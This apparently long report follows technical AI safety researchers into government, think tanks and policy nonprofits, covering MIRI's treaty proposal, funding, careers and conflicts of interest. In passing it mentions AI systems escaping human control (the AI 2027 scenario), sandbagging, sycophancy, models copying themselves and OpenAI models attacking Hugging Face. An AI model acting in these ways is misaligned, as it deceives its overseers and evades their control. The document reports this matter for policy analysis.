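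Congress too may soon need more people to prepare questions for AI companies and check their answers. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and the law firm WilmerHale predicted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that the new Congress would hold hearings on AI and issue subpoenas. Committee chairs and many staff jobs will change hands in January 2027, which should help technical advisers with Democratic connections and hurt those who work for Republican committees.

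Applications for Horizon's 2027 fellowship, which includes places in Congress, closed on 30 August, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Researchers who became interested only after the election had therefore missed the main route into legislative offices. They would have to persuade an office to hire them directly, find another programme or wait for the next round.

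## Why did some choose think tanks and policy nonprofits?

Think tanks and nonprofits let technical researchers publish their findings and argue for policies that no government yet supported. They could also hire people who couldn't work in government because of citizenship rules. But their staff had no official authority and no right to examine a lab's unreleased models, and many of the organisations depended on a few wealthy donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has explained its move from alignment research to policy in unusual detail. Few individual researchers have explained their own moves this fully, so the best clue to their motives is what the jobs offered.

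### What the jobs offered and what they lacked

Staff at a nonprofit can criticise a government without its permission. In February 2025, when the US institute seemed likely to lose most of its staff, Fortune quoted the heads of two nonprofits who attacked the planned cuts. One was Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict AI laws. NIST and the Commerce Department had not replied to Fortune's questions by publication. Nonprofits' freedom to criticise the government mattered more in 2026, after officials told the US institute to stop publishing its assessments.

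Nonprofits don't have to hire citizens, but their foreign staff still need visas. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) can sponsor visas in Britain but only in exceptional cases in the United States, according to GovAI's *Visiting Position*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, sponsors visas in both countries but doesn't guarantee them. A foreign researcher may therefore find it easier to do policy work in London than in Washington.

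Hiring can also be quick. In December 2025, *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) invited applications for a MIRI fellowship that would start early the next year. The fellowship lasted eight weeks, paid $1,200 a week and was mostly remote, so a researcher could try policy work without moving to a capital city. MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher* advertisement offered a longer-term post at $120,000 to $200,000 a year, slightly more than the US institute's technical jobs paid in 2024.

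The main disadvantage of working at a nonprofit is a lack of access and authority. Nonprofit researchers must persuade a company to give them access or rely on public information. The British and American institutes also depended on the labs' goodwill, but a minister could step in when access stopped. Nonprofit researchers also have less influence with foreign officials, as Irving found.

US tax law limits the political work of many nonprofits. MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts, but it can do only limited lobbying and cannot support candidates. The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) organisation. It could lobby freely and endorsed two candidates for Congress, but its donors got no deduction.

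### Why MIRI turned to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. In 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering, but in 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

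In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI explained why it now put policy and communications ahead of research. It thought alignment was progressing far too slowly to prevent human extinction, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more capable than some of its staff expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that human-level AI would arrive in nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

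MIRI still considered policy very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. The choice therefore depends on how pessimistic a person is about alignment. Someone who gave alignment research a 30% chance of succeeding in time and an international halt a 5% chance would have stayed in research.

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the decision in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI's greater strength in the longer term was research, and that it should do technical work useful to regulators, such as developing safety standards. She also expected persuading labs and building scientific agreement to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years. Her forecast was largely right for the United States, where SB 1047 failed and Trump revoked Biden's AI order, although the EU passed binding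 rules.

One reader of the announcement objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them thought alike, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether, a substance that light supposedly travelled through, before Einstein showed it was unnecessary. This is a good reason for someone to keep working on theory, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough would come in time.

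MIRI kept a small amount of alignment research and built two new teams, one of them for communications. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives that team's objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The team's main project in 2025 was a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Technical governance as a job

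Thiergart founded the other team, for technical governance, in February 2024. She had helped to develop activation steering, a way to change a model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it as it runs. According to MIRI's staff page, Peter Barnett had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he studied how AI systems learn what people want. He joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on alignment, so he moved into policy without changing employer. Aaron Scher had done independent alignment research and supervised projects on interpretability and on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. All three count as technical safety researchers, unlike their colleague David Abecassis, who had mainly designed video games.

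MIRI's Technical Governance Team works on technical questions that a policy's success could depend on, such as whether inspectors could tell if a data centre was training a new model or only running an old one. It also responds when governments ask for advice. Its page includes comments on a Commerce Department plan to make developers report on their most advanced models, and on the US institute's draft guidance about misuse.

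In 2024 and 2025 the team took part in the working groups for the EU's code of practice and tried to make it cover the risk that advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals. MIRI (2025) also reported that a Canadian parliamentary committee invited Bourgon to testify and that scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General invited Scher to speak about checking compliance with AI agreements. These invitations show that officials wanted to hear from the team, but they don't show whether the team changed any rule.

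### A treaty to halt superintelligence

An American or British official could hardly have published the team's most ambitious proposal, because neither government supported it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. Its main limits, like the threshold in the EU's AI Act, are based on the number of operations used to train a model.

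| Operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have prohibited its training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training between the two limits. Further training of an existing model would have its own limit of 10²³ operations.

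To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations but about two weeks to reach 10²². Under the chip rule, it would therefore be hard to break the ban in secret, but much less hard to pass 10²² without the monitoring that is supposed to start there.

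Better algorithms would weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. After *t* years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need

N = 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

which reaches 10²² after a little over four years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train in two weeks a model as capable as one that had previously required 10²⁴ operations. For this reason the treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

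The plan would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and control computing. They argue that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. Countries could also impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack the facilities, an arrangement Abecassis describes as a defensive military coalition. If the accused country had nuclear weapons, an attack could start a catastrophic war.

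The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty, but someone who put the chance at one in 10,000 would probably disagree. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. If a lab trains a model that is dangerous to run before they do, limits on training will no longer be enough.

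They also admitted that governments lacked the political will, so MIRI proposed starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by direct contact between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Support for slowing down did grow. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it favoured having a way to slow frontier AI down or halt it temporarily. This falls far short of a halt lasting decades, and there is no evidence that MIRI's treaty persuaded the company.

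### Other approaches

GovAI mainly produces analysis for officials and companies and, like most policy organisations, doesn't campaign for a halt. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025. In one project, Luca Righetti estimated what a model's score on biology tests would mean for public safety. He found that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1% if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind. The estimate is very uncertain, but officials can compare it with the cost of safeguards, which they can't do with a test score alone.

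RAND, a much larger research institute, also advises governments on military matters. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* dealt with the theft of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It described 38 ways to attack a lab. It also defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. A regulator could use these levels to specify how much protection a model needs.

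The AI Futures Project makes forecasts. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI, so he does not count as a technical safety researcher. His colleague Thomas Larsen did technical safety research at MIRI before helping found the Center for AI Policy and later joining Kokotajlo. *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in 2025, described how AI systems might take over AI research and then escape human control. A scenario like this helps officials picture a fast sequence of events, but readers can easily mistake one possible future for a firm prediction.

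METR measures what models can do. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier studied debate at OpenAI. In 2025 METR compared models with skilled people on software tasks and found that the length of tasks that models could complete with 50% reliability had been doubling about every seven months. Scher and colleagues cited this work as evidence that AI systems were getting better at pursuing goals. METR also has policy staff who compare the safety policies that labs publish, so the same organisation can test a model and advise on what its developer should promise.

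The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) trains people as well as doing research. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, at least six of whom have biographies that mention research on interpretability, evaluation or robustness. One of them is Severin Field, whose thesis used interpretability to find and alter abilities inside language models. Many of the others were lawyers, military officers, diplomats or social scientists. Technical safety researchers therefore seem to be a minority here, as they are among congressional fellows.

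### Dependence on a few donors

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In an appeal that May, Green-Lowe wrote that the center needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. It had tried eight funders, including Open Philanthropy and MIRI, without success. The center later confirmed in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down.

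The donors' reasons for refusing are less clear. Green-Lowe said that none had given him a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from others that his organisation was a poor choice. He thought they were wrong, but he also described problems that might have worried them. The organisation began with four volunteers who had no political experience, and much of that team left soon after the first professional hires. Its staff had met with congressional offices 406 times and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, but none of those bills became law.

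Readers of the appeal suggested other explanations. One thought hostile press coverage of the donors behind AI policy work might have made them more cautious. Another suspected that donors who had invested in AI companies, or whose friends had, were reluctant to fund groups that wanted to slow AI development. That reader was unsure, and pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the Center for AI Policy.

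MIRI had much more in reserve. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026. Its December fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of its $6 million target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

| Source of MIRI's new money | Amount | Share |
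|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the fundraiser | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which matched part of their gifts | $1.6 million | 10% |

Moskovitz's gift alone would pay for 15 months of work at the planned rate. He is also the main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had declined to support the Center for AI Policy. A researcher who leaves a lab for a nonprofit may escape commercial pressure, but their job can still depend on what one or two people think is worth funding.

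### Adapting to the new politics

Before it closed, the Center for AI Policy tried to win over Republicans by rewriting its model bill in April 2025 to rely more on private auditors and less on government bureaucracy. It also avoided calling for a pause. Green-Lowe found that congressional staff met that idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, while proposing compulsory audits led to further invitations. MIRI continued to argue openly for a halt, and reported that several members of Congress had told it the book had influenced their thinking. Neither approach had produced a federal law by the end of 2026.

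The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose advocacy arm had sponsored SB 1047, turned to the military and intelligence agencies. On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on testing models' hacking abilities, it launched the Frontier Security Institute in Washington. The institute would help the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and Congress understand advanced AI, according to *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). None of the institute's named leaders clearly came from alignment research. Its director, Isaac Harris, had spent 23 years in the Navy and advised the defence secretary on China, and its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, had been acting commerce secretary.

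This emphasis on national security makes good practical sense. The Trump administration lost interest in "AI safety" but kept testing models for hacking and weapons risks, so national security officials had a reason to listen and the power to act. Some security protections also help with alignment. A lab that can stop a spy from copying its model should find it easier to stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. Even MIRI's treaty would need intelligence agencies to find hidden chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, by MIRI's governance team, asked the US national security community to help prepare for international agreements. Bourgon sits with retired generals on the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Executive Committee*.

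The case against it is that security agencies want to use AI as well as control it. The Frontier Security Institute's stated purpose includes helping them acquire advanced systems, which could bring unreliable models into military use sooner. Officials who see AI mainly as a contest with China may also be less willing to accept limits that both countries share. The institute's launch announcement listed model security, military testing and use of models, and geopolitical stability as early priorities, but not alignment or loss of control. These priorities suit work on theft and misuse much better than research on whether a model has the right goals.

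Other groups sought public support. According to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, people ranked extinction below job losses and harm to relationships among their worries about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But anger at AI companies had led figures as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders to support a shared list of policy priorities. In 2026 MIRI started a daily news service that covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction, hoping that readers who come for news about jobs and privacy will take extinction more seriously.

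## What did the people who moved do next?

Most of the researchers known to have left government or policy posts kept working on AI. By December 2026, eight of 18 technical researchers with public careers had left the post they moved to. Of the six whose next job is known, two joined nonprofits, two went to universities, one went to OpenAI and one joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Only one of the eight clearly lost a post because of politics. These careers are weak evidence about everyone else who moved, because people who gave up research after leaving government are hard to find.

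### Eighteen careers

The group consists of people named in public sources who did technical research before they joined a safety institute, an executive or legislative office, or a policy organisation. Fifteen had worked on AI safety or closely related machine learning. The three marked with an asterisk are borderline because Nitarshan Rajkumar and Kiri Wagstaff had worked on AI more generally, and it isn't clear how much of Jan Brauner's research was about safety. The table includes them because there is no clearer public case from executive offices, legislative offices or the EU AI Office.

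| Name | Earlier work | Government or policy post | Reason for leaving | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind | UK institute, April 2024 to 2026 | Family | Co-founder of Resolution |
| David Krueger | Alignment at Cambridge | UK institute, six months from 2023 | Temporary role | Professor in Montreal |
| Tomek Korbak | Honesty training at Anthropic | UK institute | Not stated | OpenAI |
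| Joseph Bloom | Independent interpretability research | UK institute | – | In post |
| Alexandra Souly | Machine learning at University College London | UK institute | – | In post |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | Postdoctoral research at New York University | UK institute | – | In post |
| Jacob Merizian | Interpretability and model training | UK institute | – | In post |
| Martin Soto | Research on AI self-awareness | UK institute | – | In post, April 2025 |
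| Katarina Slama | Model behaviour at OpenAI | UK institute | – | In post, March 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment at OpenAI and his own nonprofit | US institute, head of AI safety from 2024 to 2026 | Not stated | OpenAI Foundation board |
| Collin Burns | Alignment at OpenAI, then Anthropic | US institute, a few days in April 2026 | Removed | Not stated |
| Tony Wang | Affiliated with FAR.AI | US institute, from summer 2024 | – | In post, 2024 |
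| Jan Brauner* | Research at Oxford and RAND | EU AI Office | – | In post, 2025 |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar* | AI research at Mila in Montreal | Adviser to the British technology secretary, until August 2024 | Not stated | Oxford fellow and Cambridge PhD candidate |
| Kiri Wagstaff* | Machine learning at NASA | US Senate office, until August 2024 | Fellowship ended | Not stated |
| Peter Barnett | Alignment at Berkeley and MIRI | MIRI governance team | – | In post, December 2025 |
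| Aaron Scher | Independent alignment research | MIRI governance team | – | In post, 2025 |
| Thomas Larsen | Safety research at MIRI | Center for AI Policy | Not stated | AI Futures Project, 2025 |

Some of these entries may be out of date. SCAI's *Martin Soto* (2025) and LLMpeople's online directory entry *Katarina Slama* show where two people worked on particular dates, and either could have changed jobs since. Many of the other profiles are undated.

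The group is also biased toward people whose careers are publicly documented. Nine people, half the group, come from the UK institute, and the training fellowship MATS published profiles of five of them, including Asa Cooper Stickland and Merizian. MATS writes about people who teach or have trained in AI safety. A researcher who left government for a bank, or couldn't find another research job, would have no such profile. Famous people are also easier to follow because newspapers report their new jobs.

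The table leaves out two people from the UK institute whose earlier work is unclear. Ollie Matthews went from its control team to OpenAI's alignment team, according to MATS, and Jacob Pfau left its alignment team to help found Resolution.

### Irving goes back to alignment research

Irving had left the UK institute by late June 2026, about two years after he started. He told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and that the San Francisco Bay Area and London were the two places where he could do his work. He had mixed feelings about leaving, and in *Reflections on AISI* he said he would continue to advise the institute.

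He then co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. The launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, lists seven founders. Four came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and three from the UK institute. One of those three, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led strategy and operations for the institute's £30 million Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, and was not a technical researcher.

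Resolution studies whether a training method would still work on AI far more capable than today's. Labs mostly experiment on the models they have, which may behave differently from a superintelligent one. Resolution's researchers plan to write a simplified mathematical model of a training method, try to prove that the method succeeds or fails, and then check the result with small experiments. They expect AI to speed this up, since a computer can check a proof more easily than it can judge a vague research idea.

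The founders gave two reasons for not joining a lab. Their research might show that alignment is harder than the labs hope, and they thought it would be easier to "yell" about that from outside. They also feared that a lab's urgent problems would pull them away from unusual ideas.

Resolution initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving promised $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the nonprofit needs. The process took only six weeks from the first conversation, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Two years in government clearly hadn't stopped Irving from raising money for research. But the launch announcement relied heavily on his work at OpenAI and DeepMind, so the grant is weak evidence of how a less famous researcher would fare.

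Resolution's success may also hurt the UK institute, which already struggled to hire senior researchers. More of the institute's alignment team were due to join Resolution. Its founders admitted that experienced researchers were scarce and that their organization might make the shortage worse.

### Christiano joins the board of the OpenAI Foundation

Christiano, whose appointment to the US institute caused a dispute in 2024, worked there under both Biden and Trump. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business and owns a large stake in it. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across the company.

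Reports differed on how much power he would have. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he would join the boards of both the nonprofit and the business. The OpenAI Foundation specified that he would attend the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

The accounts also differed about whether he had left the government. The Foundation's announcement described him as a current senior technical adviser at the US institute. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left the institute but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. Most likely, he gave up his job as head of AI safety and kept a smaller advisory role. He has not publicly explained the change, so there is no good reason to attribute it to politics or a better offer.

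### Krueger returns to university

The UK government brought Krueger in for a limited role, helping to plan the taskforce's research before the Bletchley summit, and he left after six months.

He then moved to the University of Montreal as an assistant professor and in 2025 received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post funded through Canada's national AI strategy. CIFAR's profile of him, *David Krueger*, describes his work as a mix of technical research, education, governance and advocacy, all meant to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2025 he also founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to organise the public to confront AI's risks.

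A civil servant could not easily have run a public campaign of that kind. But Krueger had been an advocate before he joined the taskforce, and had initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction risk of May 2023. His time in government seems to have interrupted his earlier career only briefly, with no sign that it changed his direction.

### Why people left and where they went

Of the eight people who left, Burns lost his post for political reasons, Irving moved for his family, and Krueger and Wagstaff had temporary roles. The other four have given no public reason. None of the eight is known to have said they left for a better offer, although people rarely announce that. Korbak's move to OpenAI probably brought a large pay rise, since government salaries are far below those at the labs, but he may have had other reasons.

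Politics would probably account for more departures if the table included more Americans. Only three of the 18 people worked at the US institute. The British institute continued its work under three prime ministers, so its researchers had less reason to leave when the government changed.

Some people moved between governments. At least two members of the EU AI Office joined the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer, which found their posts on LinkedIn but did not name them or give their reasons. The UK institute could pay more than normal civil service rates, and it had started with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million budget of the EU office. Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from London to the EU's safety unit.

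Rajkumar helped shape EU rules without becoming an EU official. After he left the British government, he became a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at the UK institute, moved to the think tank GovAI and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours.

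Some people kept advising government after leaving their full-time posts, including Irving, Christiano and Jade Leung, the policy specialist who became the UK institute's vice-chair. This lets governments keep some access to scarce expertise, but the advisers then have two sets of loyalties.

### Selling shares and stepping aside

Governments deal with these conflicts of interest in two main ways. An official can divest, which means selling the shares that create the conflict. Or the official can keep the outside interest and recuse themselves, which means taking no part in decisions that affect it.

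Ian Hogarth, the chair of the UK institute, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the government, The New York Times reported. He did not say how much he had owned, but he called the decision "expensive" and said he had a mortgage. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was expected to be worth $900 billion soon. A $100,000 stake at the first valuation would be worth up to $22.5 million at the second, depending on how much new shares had diluted it.

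Hogarth was an investor, but alignment researchers from labs can face the same choice, because labs often pay staff partly in shares. Someone who has to sell their shares before joining a government gives up a higher salary and any later rise in their value.

Christiano has separated his roles both by leaving a position and by recusing himself. When he joined the US institute in 2024, he left the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, Financial News reported. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two years later, he kept his advisory role in government and agreed to recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

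The second part of that promise also bars Christiano from helping to test models from Anthropic or Google, which makes sense because a bad result for a competitor could benefit OpenAI. But designing and running tests had been his main duty at the institute, so the government has lost his help with the work he knew best. It is less clear what he should do about general guidance, such as a standard for reporting accidents, which would apply to OpenAI and every other large developer.

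Selling shares costs the official money, but if the official recuses themselves instead, the government goes without some of their expertise. Recusal is also harder for outsiders to check, because few people can see who took part in an internal discussion.

Other rules apply after people leave government. Rishi Sunak, who had founded the UK institute as prime minister, later wanted to advise Anthropic. ACOBA, a committee that vets former ministers' jobs, examined the decisions he had made in office and the information and influence he could offer the company. Its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* approved the role with conditions, including a limit on its scope. Staff of the 2023 taskforce also had to follow their department's rules on later jobs. It isn't clear what conditions, if any, applied when Korbak and Matthews went to OpenAI.

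### The worry about ties to industry

Critics fear that labs hire former officials to gain influence over regulation. Financial News listed several recent cases. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026, and Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, to its board. In Britain, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford joined Anthropic after helping to set up the 2023 taskforce and the Bletchley summit.

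Clifford still chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, when he took the Anthropic job. He resigned from the agency in September after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). He said he didn't want his new job to distract from the agency's work. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had accused him of impropriety, but also that the same small group of people kept turning up as customers, suppliers and policymakers.

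None of these men was an alignment researcher, and labs probably wanted them for their political knowledge and contacts. Technical researchers pose different risks. Someone who hopes to work at a lab later might hesitate to embarrass it with a harsh test result. A lab that hires a government tester also gains someone who knows how the government looks for weaknesses and may have seen competitors' confidential results. There is no public evidence that anyone in the table softened a test or passed on such information.

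Close personal and professional ties can also make independence hard to judge. Christiano once lived with Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that produced METR. In August 2026, METR published the first independent findings on how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. A month later, Christiano joined the board that oversees OpenAI.

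The table only partly supports the usual reply, that governments need people who have worked at labs because few others know how companies build the most capable models. As far as their public profiles show, only five of the 18 (Irving, Korbak, Slama, Christiano and Burns) had held staff jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind before they moved. Krueger had been an intern at DeepMind. Most of the others came from universities, nonprofits or independent research. But three of the five got very senior jobs, Irving as chief scientist, Christiano as head of AI safety and Burns as director. A government that refused to hire from labs could still find capable testers, but it would have far fewer candidates for leadership jobs.

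The OpenAI Foundation made a similar argument about Christiano from the company's side, calling him an independent voice who would challenge its assumptions. The Foundation has an obvious interest in describing him that way, but two months after his appointment Christiano was publicly warning of a high risk of an AI takeover, something a company would be unlikely to ask a friendly director to say.

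### Does government service harm a research career?

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that people early in their careers could "have it all" at the UK institute, by which he meant a public mission, advanced safety research and good mentors. He was encouraging people to apply at the time. He also told 80,000 Hours that the institute was slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, but became more bureaucratic as it grew.

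Several careers in the table fit his claim. Bloom's team at the institute has published research on sandbagging, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*. Souly and Cooper Stickland supervise younger researchers while working at the institute, according to MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*. Korbak studied AI control at the institute and now works on monitoring AI agents for misalignment at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*. The subjects are closely related, so what he learned in government was probably useful to OpenAI.

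All six people with a known next job also stayed in AI research or policy. But six is a small number. Suppose that one in five people who left had to give up this kind of work. The chance of picking six at random and finding that all of them had stayed in it would be

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. And these six weren't picked at random. The people whose careers suffered are the ones most likely to be missing, so the table can show that a researcher can return to a good job but not how often this happens.

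It also can't show what people would have achieved if they had stayed. Irving spent most of his later time at the institute advising other teams, and he might have published more of his own research at DeepMind. A junior researcher with protected time for experiments would give up less. Secrecy could hurt a career more, because a scientist who spends two years on classified or unpublished tests has little to show the next employer. That risk grew at the US institute after officials paused its public reports in June 2026.

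Few people have publicly said that government service hurt their research. Irving had expected it to hurt his, but he later changed his mind. The low pay is a real drawback, but it doesn't in itself damage a research career.

Burns is the clearest case against Irving's view, because he left Anthropic for a government post and lost it within days. His well-known earlier research should help him find another post, but a less established researcher who gave up a job for the same offer could have had much more trouble recovering.
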